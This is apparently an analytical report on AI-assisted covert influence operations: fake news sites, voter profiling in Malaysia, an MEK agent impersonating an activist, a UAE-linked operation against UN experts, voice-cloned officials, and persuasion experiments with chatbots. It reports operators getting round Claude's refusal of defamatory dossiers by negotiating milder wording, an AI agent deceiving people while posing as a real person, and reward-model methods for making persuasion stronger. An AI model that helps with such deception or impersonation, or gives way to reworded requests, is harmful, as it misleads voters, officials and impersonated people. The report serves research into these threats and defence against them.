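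The total works out at roughly 650 articles a week. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency, with a team of 400, peaked at almost 1,000 items a week around the 2016 American election. The two are only loosely comparable, because the agency wrote its own posts and ran hundreds of pages and accounts, while DC Weekly reused other people's reporting. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on DC Weekly.

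To measure its range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates what share of an article belongs to each one. They then calculated the entropy of each article:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the article on topic *i*. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the article spreads more evenly over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. With natural logarithms, an article split 92% to 8% between two topics would score about 0.28, and one split 84% to 16% about 0.44.

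Average entropy is an imperfect measure of a site's breadth, because a site that covered 28 topics in 28 single-topic articles would score zero. The change in sources is more convincing evidence. The model could translate Russian articles and add the desired slant to mainstream American ones, so the operators no longer needed to find articles that already had that slant.

The mix of subjects also changed. A second program scored how strongly each article matched a subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Guns and crime still rose substantially after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked on October 7. The researchers could not tell whether the operators intended the shift, and some of it may reflect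 what Fox News was covering.

To test persuasiveness, they surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. In both periods, people who read an article agreed with its main claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period's articles they read. With only ten articles per period, the survey could have missed a small loss of quality. Still, the older articles were copied from practised partisan writers, so GPT-3 faced a demanding comparison.

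Most of these articles probably served as background for DC Weekly's more valuable product, a set of over a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, which looked more believable on a busy news site. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The model made it cheaper to keep the site filled with articles, and several similar sites appeared within months of its exposure in December 2023.

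### Why established outlets reached more people

The operations that got into established media generally received the highest ratings on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Main route to an audience | Rating or measured views |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Schools, then Peruvian and Polish news outlets | Category Five |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Russia) | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | Category Four |
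| Bogus Bylines (Iran), articles | About a dozen online outlets | Category Four |
| Three Iranian institutions | Iranian messaging apps and foreign social media | Category Three |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Social media and Telegram channels | Low end of Category Three |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran), comments | Social media | Category Two |
| Four Russian state-media accounts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | No overall rating; about 2,090 views for one matched post |

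Radio Lengo Songo had a frequency, a schedule and listeners years before its Russian coordinator could have used Claude. Radio listeners tune in without choosing each item, whereas a new social media account starts with no followers and has to attract attention with each post. A story carried by an established outlet also benefits from that outlet's reputation, and other outlets can cite it.

Bogus Bylines comes closest to a direct comparison of articles and comments, because the same operators used the same chatbot for both. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets that carried the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though most may never have seen the articles. The operators also put more effort into the articles, so the outlet may not explain the whole difference.

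OpenAI found a similar pattern across 30 covert operations it had exposed over two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Operations that placed material in real media tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition if the Breakout Scale is the measure, because amplification by mainstream media puts an operation in Category Four.

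The ratings also apply to whole operations, not to the chatbot's contribution. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted, because the Peruvian hoax drew a response from a politician. On its own service, OpenAI mostly saw the operators writing reports about their work. No operation scored above Category Two in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The rise from Two to Five does not show that better models made propaganda more effective, because the later operation used different methods and a lot of human labour.

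### What view counts can show

A low view count is good evidence that few people saw a post on a given channel. An operation that depends on such posts to reach a mass audience has probably failed if all of them have low counts. The Burke Institute's ordinary posts had low view counts, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Counts can easily miss other copies, however. The Sputnik Moldova post with about 2,090 views was the only exact match Anthropic found for that text, but RIA Novosti published slightly different versions of the headline, and other pro-Kremlin sites republished its article. Radio has no public view counter. Some counts are also low because the provider closed the account before the operation had built an audience, so they don't show how many people it would have reached.

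View counts would have been useless for measuring the effect of the hoax in Peru, because it only needed a school to believe an email, a journalist to report the event and a politician to respond.

High view counts can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation whose YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or about 5,100 per video. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that news media had cited them. In 2024, it had placed the operation in Category Three, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional.

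Operators' own accounts of their success are even less reliable. The people behind Dark Clark took credit in their internal reports for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value. OpenAI had better evidence that the Peruvian hoax had worked, because it could find the resulting stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

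## Influence sold as a service: fake newsrooms and voter targeting in Malaysia

A firm that sells influence has an even stronger reason to exaggerate its results, because it has to show them to paying clients. Influence as a service means a company plans and runs covert campaigns for whoever hires it. Anthropic traced two large operations of this kind, one to an advertising agency in France and the other to a technology company in Turkey. Neither had an audience like Sputnik's or Radio Lengo Songo's, so the operators built their own outlets and gave them fake followers.

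### Seventy newsrooms from one agency

The French agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 news websites through a single Claude account. Each site looked like an independent local newsroom, with invented reporters and a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories and spread them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and concentrated on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

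Publication was largely automatic. Every request to Claude specified an exact length, three or four links to other articles on the same site, and a fixed format so that a program could read and publish the article. The operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which could bring in readers who had never heard of the sites.

Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and adapted others from the work of real journalists. The operators had it slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, add a political angle to stories that had none, and remove stories from their original context and move them to unrelated countries.

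Anthropic concluded that the network changed its politics according to who was paying. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not confirm any client's identity, and the opposing slants could have other explanations. Operators who want visitors from search engines have a reason to publish a lot of whatever each audience likes. Many of the articles may also have been filler to make the sites look real, as most of DC Weekly's probably were.

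The best evidence that the network had a client concerns Congo. The sites carried 318 articles about the country, less than 4% of their total, and these typically supported its government's position on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. But in the network's first weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to Congo, and its Congolese news page was its most shared account. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. Anthropic thought one or more customers with a stake in the conflict might have been involved, and found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

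The 2023 forecast predicted that endless rewording would make propaganda harder to discover. In this case, the wording mattered less than the infrastructure. Investigators could connect the websites to a single account because the operators had registered them from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them all on one system.

### From voter data to message in Malaysia

The platform that Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul, posed as a tool for countering disinformation. Its own documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The operator used Claude to build most parts of the platform, including a system for profiling and targeting Malaysian voters.

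The first step was to load data. The operator gave the system census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records.

The next step was to divide the electorate into segments, groups that a campaign expects to respond to similar messages. The segments were Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, each electing one member. The system focused on race, religion and royalty, which are sensitive subjects in a country with a Malay Muslim majority, large Chinese and Indian minorities, and hereditary rulers in nine states.

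A campaign then picks a message for each segment. Suppose one constituency is mostly rural and Muslim, another is mostly urban and Chinese, and both had close results at the last election. An operator might promote a story about religious schools in the first and one about business licences in the second, and ignore constituencies where one party always wins easily.

The platform had two main sources of political material. One was Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site whose web address the operator registered on May 10, 2026. The site published articles from real Malaysian outlets under invented names after Claude had rewritten them several times. It also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, such as Sputnik and Xinhua, without attribution. The other was a set of fake intelligence dossiers that made false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society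 organisations. Claude searched for evidence of the allegations against named people and found none. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused some requests, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued.

The operator had about 1,000 fake X accounts to spread this material. The software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before deploying it, and regularly changed the account's internet address to avoid detection. A client could set how many artificial views each target should receive.

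The weakest step in this process is matching messages to segments. Anthropic published no example of a message written for a particular constituency and did not explain how the operator would have delivered one. Fake accounts can inflate a post's engagement numbers, but they cannot target it at the voters of one district. A constituency profile also describes an average, so a message that fits it will suit many residents badly. The case is good evidence that a vendor could sort an electorate cheaply, but much weaker evidence that voters received messages chosen for them. Only experiments can test whether such messages would have persuaded them.

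The figures for the Malaysian operation also vary in quality.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 fake X accounts | Anthropic's investigation |
| 222 constituencies and millions of voter records | Anthropic's account of the data in the targeting system |
| One million artificial views for the prime minister's account | A request that Anthropic saw, which does not show that the views followed |
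| Engagement in the millions for a senior official's account | The operator's own dashboard, which counted activity by its fake accounts and which Anthropic could not verify |

### Denials and an investigation

BBS Teknoloji rejected the allegations the day after Anthropic published them, according to 12punto's *Anthropic'ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reported that the company blamed a similarity of names. If so, BBS Teknoloji had nothing to do with the platform. Anthropic wrote of "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri but did not explain them in its account of the case, so outsiders can't easily judge the dispute.

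The youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association and the Barisan Nasional coalition called for a joint investigation and stronger laws, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the national regulator, began to review the case. The communications ministry told parliament in mid-November that the MCMC was seeking details from Anthropic about who was behind the operation, Vila Camino (2026) reported in *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA*.

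On November 23, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the MCMC had made no further progress in its inquiry because Anthropic had not replied (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). An opposition member complained that Teo had given the same answer on November 11.

Anthropic found that the operator had pursued a contract with the MCMC, Malaysia's communications regulator, but saw no evidence that it got one. The MCMC is investigating that same operator, in a case where someone requested a million fake views for the country's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Neither fact implies that the regulator or Anwar did anything wrong, but an inquiry by a more independent body would be easier to trust.

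### One template for politicians and shops

The Kenyan operator who requested posts in batches of 50 ran a much smaller business. In the political batches, some posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, under hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election. The operator also worked for retail brands, using marketing names that included "Elkins Marketer". In one job, the operator turned a promotional announcement into posts that seemed to come from ordinary customers and put a link in every fifth one.

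The political and commercial jobs needed the same product, a crowd of apparent strangers who all liked the same thing. Shops need advertising every month, so commercial work can keep the accounts active and the staff paid during the years between elections. It also makes the business look ordinary.

Anthropic found no evidence that the Kenyan government was involved. It thought the operation was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but could not identify the organisation responsible. It noted that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message, so the operator may have automated an existing practice.

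A Russian operation followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes accounts that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised Ukraine, but also generated advertisements for what looked like Russian companies, some of them for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI considered this mix consistent with a marketing company that sold covert influence alongside ordinary advertising.

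### Profiling people from their own messages

The Malaysian platform sorted people mainly by where they lived. Another operation built profiles of individuals from what they had written. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exile movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media outlets.

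The operators first collected material from more than 500 social media channels and used it to profile people inside Iran. They grouped these people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to adapt their messages to each group.

The operators also impersonated a real activist. They had an AI agent running on Claude copy his Telegram account, read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knew, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an account run with AI. They then analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people. On one occasion, the impersonation accounts sent a made-up breaking news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

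This is microtargeting in the full sense, and it did not have Malaysia's delivery problem. A private message reaches the person the operator chose and appears to come from someone that person already trusts. But the method depends on a stolen identity and an existing circle of contacts, so it is hard to extend to a whole electorate. It can also put its targets at risk if the Iranian authorities obtain a file that combines a person's city, politics and arrest record.

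The operators repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract", which suggests that some were contractors. But a committee approved their work and they often referred to the movement's leaders, so it is unclear whether the operation involved a hired firm. Anthropic thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

### What a client gets from hiring a firm

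The most obvious benefit of hiring a firm is deniability. A provider can see what a firm asks its chatbot to write, but may not see the contract or invoice behind the request. So Anthropic could trace 70 websites to LKM without learning who had commissioned the articles. According to 12punto, Anthropic also found no evidence that Anwar Ibrahim, his party or the Malaysian government had ordered the operation in Malaysia, and the source of the money is unknown.

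The politician who benefits from a campaign is not always the client. A supporter might pay for fake views without telling the politician, or a vendor might generate them to demonstrate its product. Deniability protects guilty clients, but it also makes it hard for innocent politicians to prove that they didn't hire the vendor.

Hiring a firm can also be cheaper than building the same operation, because the firm can reuse its software and accounts across clients. If a platform costs $200,000 to build and ten clients split the cost equally, each pays $20,000 plus the cost of its own campaign. Language models reduce the cost of both the software and the writing. Anthropic published no prices for either firm, so it is unclear how much of the saving goes to clients and how much the firms keep.

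The third benefit is access to skills. A local party may have nobody who can combine census data with voter records or keep 1,000 fake accounts from being banned. The operator in Malaysia used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build its dashboards, so models are making some of these skills easier to acquire. This helps small firms enter the market, but it could also take away some of their customers. The Bangladeshi operator produced hundreds of false stories without hiring anyone. As more clients learn to do the technical work themselves, firms may have to rely more on selling deniability and established accounts.

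Clients also take a risk, because they usually know less than the vendor about whether the campaign is working. A politician who buys a million views may see the count rise as promised even though no voter has watched anything, because the vendor controls both the fake accounts and the dashboard that reports the views.

### Few signs of a real audience

Anthropic placed both the LKM network and the Malaysian platform in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, because their material appeared in several places but did not spread to real communities. Most of the LKM articles it identified drew little visible engagement, but likes and shares would not include people who arrived through a search engine and left without reacting, and Anthropic gave no figures for visits to the sites. Anthropic wrote that it had stopped the network early, but the network probably had at least four months to find readers,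 because most of the fake accounts dated from June and July 2025 and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards.

The Malaysian operation had less time. Malaysia Pulse was at most a few months old when Anthropic closed the account, and the YouTube channel linked to the operation had published only one video.

Anthropic went further in the Kenyan case and wrote that the posts had failed to reach or influence any real people. This is probably too strong, because a provider cannot see everyone who reads a public post, and few readers leave any trace. The exile movement's operation certainly reached some real people, since its operators talked to them, but Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the operation's public accounts attracted.

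OpenAI reported that Stop News's main X account for Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and that none of its posts appeared to have more than four reposts. The operation's TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers and 56 videos, one with 63,300 views and another with 87. Stop News's partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. Its operators had exploited technical flaws to add their own material to those sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI has since lowered the operation from Category Three to Category Two.

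## Profiling, lobbying and impersonating officials

An operation aimed at officials can succeed by persuading only a few people. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator rejected two rules on gas appliances by seven votes to five, so two members could have reversed the result by changing their votes. An operator can also learn much more about a board member or legislator than about a typical voter, because officials' voting records, appointment diaries and hours of recorded speeches are public.

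Officials rely on letters from constituents, testimony from witnesses and calls from people they trust to learn what is happening, and an operator can fake all of these. But officials have some protection that the public lacks, because they have staff who can check a letter, and they can question a witness or phone a colleague.

### The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates

Anthropic found that one Claude user had prepared material for several of these channels at once. It linked the work "with high confidence" to government officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The main target was the Muslim Brotherhood, a Sunni Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928. The operation also concerned the war in Sudan, where the army has fought the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. Aid workers put the death toll above 200,000, according to AFP's *Emirados usaram IA contra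 especialistas da ONU sobre Sudão, diz Anthropic* (2026).

UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the RSF, which the UAE denies. Critics of the Sudanese army accuse it of links to the Brotherhood, which the army denies. Material against the Brotherhood could therefore also damage the army, the RSF's opponent.

The user ran an AI persona called Deadshot on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a standing file gave Claude the mission to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". With Claude's help, the user researched prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and built a personal file on each. Anthropic did not name the 18 members, so outsiders can't tell whether they had particular influence over policy on Sudan or the Brotherhood.

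Other work was meant for the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that allows accredited non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to speak. Posing as a real Sudanese human rights organisation, the user wrote full testimony for two named people to deliver at the council's 62nd session. On the user's instructions, neither speech mentioned the UAE. The user also set up a front NGO that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, and published state-written human rights reports under the front's name.

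The UAE can and does speak openly at the council. In February 2026, one of its diplomats used the right of reply to reject "false and baseless accusations" from one of Sudan's warring parties, according to *UAE refutes false accusations made before Human Rights Council* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency, WAM. Delegates knew the statement served the UAE's interests. They would probably give more weight to a Sudanese witness, because they would assume that no government had written the testimony.

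The user also compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts appointed by the council, who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. According to AFP, the dossiers were meant to discredit them. If diplomats stop trusting a rapporteur, they may ignore the findings even if nobody rebuts them. The UAE had a lot at stake in such findings. A week before Anthropic published its report, a UN fact-finding mission said that private companies and recruiters operating from countries including the UAE had helped deliver weapons and personnel to the RSF, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026).

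Anthropic based its attribution partly on the standing file, which listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. It also found that the user had paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. This is reasonable evidence that the user was working for the state, but it does not prove that the named officials ordered the operation or received anything from it. Emirati authorities did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. The February statement came months before Anthropic's report.

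It is also unclear whether the testimony and dossiers reached the people they were written for. In its detailed account of the case, Anthropic said it could not confirm whether any of them had, but a list of trends near the start of the report's influence operations section describes testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The more cautious version is safer because it comes from the detailed account. The UN broadcasts and archives the council's public meetings, so anyone who knew the two speakers' names could probably check whether the testimony was delivered, but Anthropic did not publish the names.

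Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because it ran on several social media platforms. On June 4, 2026, for example, the operation's X accounts posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists. The rating therefore reflects the most public part of the operation and has little to do with the files, dossiers or testimony.

### GoLaxy's profiles of American politicians

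Documents from GoLaxy, the Chinese company behind the "Smart Propaganda System", describe profiling on a much larger scale. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. A security researcher sent the documents to Vanderbilt University in April 2025, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). They seem to have come from an employee angry about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The archive is now public as *The GoLaxy Documents*, which this report cites under the names of Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt researchers who analysed it.

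In one document, GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. Defense One described them as sitting members, while The New York Times wrote "current and former". The Times is more likely to be right, because most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and some of the members in them would have left Congress by 2025. Everyone on the list was a Republican, though the Times thought it likely that the company had also collected information on Democrats. GoLaxy also tracked more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump.

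GoLaxy called the Times' information about it "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling, and said that its products were "mainly based on open-source data, without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That statement does not rule out gathering officials' posts as part of a wider collection. According to the documents, the company collected four million posts a day from X alone, which would include many by politicians. However, a list of 117 names suggests that somebody had singled politicians out. After the Times contacted it, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website, which makes its denial less convincing but does not confirm what was in the profiles.

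Lobbying firms and embassies routinely keep notes on how legislators vote and what they care about. A file that recorded a legislator's debts or private messages would be much more dangerous, because somebody could use it for blackmail. The documents do not show how detailed the American profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them. Former US officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of the company running influence operations in the United States.

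There is more evidence that GoLaxy acted on its data in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to the documents, it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts during the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, then spread messages that played down opposition to the law. In December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwanese public opinion. It is not clear whether its system wrote and distributed any of these messages automatically.

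It is also uncertain how well these campaigns worked. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise for the government's pandemic policies, but public opposition eventually forced the government to change course. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, called GoLaxy "incredibly important" but questioned whether China could do everything it claimed. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Defense One it remained unclear whether AI increased the impact of influence operations.

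Compiling such files has become cheaper. Anthropic described a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. This could mean files on junior legislators and their aides, who might not previously have been worth an analyst's time.

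Turning a profile into a personal message has been cheap since at least 2023. That year, Julian Hazell, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used OpenAI's models to write deceptive emails to more than 600 British members of Parliament, each based on public information about the recipient. Each email cost a small fraction of a penny. He did not send them, so the study did not measure how many politicians would fall for them. Models have improved so much since then that the study is now mainly of historical interest.

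### Letters from invented constituents

The best evidence of how officials respond to machine-written letters comes from a 2020 field experiment by the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, published in 2023 as *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*. The legislative offices in the experiment did not know at the time that they were taking part.

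Students wrote letters taking left-wing or right-wing positions on guns, abortion, policing, education, health care and taxes. Kreps and Kriner gave examples of human writing to GPT-3, which produced many more letters of the same kind. They then sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators, choosing at random whether a legislator got a human-written or a machine-written letter. They measured how often the offices replied, assuming that staff would be less likely to answer a letter they thought was fake.

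Legislators' offices replied to 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones. The 1.9 percentage point difference was statistically significant but small. At these rates, an operator using GPT-3 would need to send about 1,120 letters to get as many replies as 1,000 human-written ones. The reply rates were almost the same for letters on guns and health care, and slightly higher for the machine-written letters on education.

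The reply rate is an imperfect measure of whether the letters fooled anyone, because an office may send a standard reply without reading a letter closely, or ignore a letter it believes is real. A reply also does not show that the letter changed the legislator's view. It does show that a person or an automatic system treated the letter as worth answering. An office that tallies opinions might count it as coming from one more voter who cares about guns.

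After the experiment, Kreps and Kriner told the legislators what they had done and asked how they spotted fake letters. Some mentioned the lack of local detail. Others represented districts so small that they could tell when a name didn't belong to a constituent. An operator with a voter file could get around both checks by mentioning a local street or school and using a real resident's name. GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, which would probably do at least as well as the students.

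Since 2020, staff in the US Congress have started using chatbots to sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This could make false letters more effective. If a chatbot condenses 500 emails into a sentence about strong opposition to a bill, nobody may read enough of them to become suspicious. If the office asked it to, the same software could also help staff by checking every sender's address against the district, which would be tedious to do by hand.

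### Comments to a Californian air-quality regulator

Public consultations are easier to flood than a legislator's inbox, because agencies have to accept comments from anyone. The medical student who sent comments written by GPT-2 to Idaho's Medicaid programme in 2019 did it as a test. A more recent case in Southern California involved a real campaign and a close vote.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It had proposed two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas models to ones that produce no emissions in the home. The district received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules before its board rejected the proposal in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had organised the comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for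 advocacy campaigns.

Such a platform can be used honestly. Campaign groups have long given their supporters letters to sign, and a resident who asks a model to turn a complaint about the price of a new furnace into a polite email is still expressing a real opinion. But sending a comment in someone's name without their agreement is deceptive. The district's staff contacted a small number of the apparent senders, and at least three said they knew nothing about the messages.

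Three people are enough to justify an investigation but not to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. The staff contacted only a few senders, and those who had written may have been less likely to answer. A random sample would give a much better estimate. If the staff reached 400 randomly chosen senders and 40 denied writing, the true share of false comments would probably be between 7% and 13%. Agencies could do this routinely with a few days' work, although they would not learn whether a model had written the genuine comments.

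The vote was close enough that the comments could have changed the result, but nobody has shown that they did. The board also heard objections from industry and local politicians, and some members may have opposed the rules anyway.

People can fake comments on this scale without a language model. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 decision on net neutrality were fake. The broadband industry had funded a campaign responsible for about 8.5 million of them. Language models therefore add risk less by increasing the volume of comments than by varying their wording, which defeats a search for copied text. Checking that the sender exists and agreed to the comment works regardless of the wording.

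### Imitated voices

Impersonation exploits an official's trust in a particular person. The MEK operators did this in writing when they copied an Iranian activist's Telegram account and talked to his contacts. Operators can also do it in speech with voice-cloning software, which analyses a recording of someone's voice and then reads any text aloud in that voice. A short recording is often enough, and hours of clear speech from most senior politicians are available online. The operator can write the script or have a language model write it.

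In mid-June 2025, someone created an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them and sending one a text invitation to talk on Signal. A State Department cable, which The Washington Post reported in July, suggested that the aim was to gain access to information or accounts. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated.

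The Rubio case was one of several in which someone used the identity of a senior official to reach other powerful people.

| When | Who was imitated | Who was contacted | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, on a live video call | US Senator Ben Cardin | Cardin became suspicious and ended the call |
| February 2025 | Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister | Prominent Italian business figures | One sent almost €1 million, which police later froze |
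| Spring 2025 | Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff | Senators, governors and executives | The FBI investigated; some people had heard a voice like hers |
| June 2025 | Marco Rubio | Foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress | No known success |

The call to Cardin is the closest of these to an influence operation. The caller made the senator suspicious by asking politically charged questions about the coming American election and pressing him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. His answers could have been useful to the caller even if the call had not changed his opinion, because the caller might have published a recording. The Italian case was ordinary fraud, but it has the clearest evidence of an effect because a bank transfer is much easier to trace than a change of opinion.

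In December 2025, after the Rubio case, the FBI warned that people were still impersonating senior officials, and traced the activity back to 2023. The impostors had posed as White House and cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and their targets included officials' relatives and friends. They typically started with a text message, moved the conversation to an encrypted app, and discussed a subject the target knew well before asking for something such as a login code, a copy of a passport, a money transfer or an introduction to somebody else.

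The login code and the introduction could both help an impostor reach the next target. A code may let the impostor take over a real account and its contact list, then send the next message from that account. This matters more than a slightly better voice imitation, because people who recognise an account have less reason to question what they hear.

Prosecutors can use laws on synthetic voices against an impostor only if investigators can identify the person and bring them before a court. Officials can protect themselves more directly by ending the call and phoning back on a number they already had. This works even against a perfect imitation, unless the impostor has also taken over that phone line.

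## Experiments on political persuasion and personal targeting

Experiments can show whether talking to a chatbot changes participants' minds, whereas view counts and operators' logs can't show whether a campaign aimed at the public has changed anyone's. Researchers randomly assign some participants to talk to a chatbot and others not to, then compare the two groups' opinions. If the groups are large, they should be alike in every other way, so the conversation probably caused any clear difference between them.

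*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiments of this kind up to that time. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 42,357 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Many took part more than once, giving 76,977 sets of answers.

The researchers used 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as health care, immigration and housing. Each participant rated their agreement with one position from 0 to 100 and explained their rating. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the position again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of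 ten points could mean an average rating of 60 instead of 50, not that one person in ten changed sides.

Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an American study, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British result is more convincing because its sample was much larger.

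### What made the models more persuasive

| What the researchers changed | Average gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Reward-model selection of replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward-model selection of replies, companies' closed models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
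| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row uses computing power as a measure of model size. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them the same post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Those two versions were probably the same size, so the difference most likely came from a change in OpenAI's post-training.

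The researchers tried two kinds of post-training of their own. One trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but produced no significant gain. The other used a reward model, a second model that scores the first model's replies. To build it, they used 56,283 conversations for which they had the participant's opinion before and after, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation up to that point, how much the participant's opinion would change.

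In a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The reward model scored each draft on how much it was likely to persuade the participant, who saw only the one with the highest score. If someone objected to the cost of a new railway, for example, one draft might compare it with the cost of a motorway, another might tell a commuter's story, and a third might dispute the figure. The method did not change the chatbot's parameters. It added less to the persuasiveness of companies' closed models, perhaps because their drafts resembled one another and left less to choose from.

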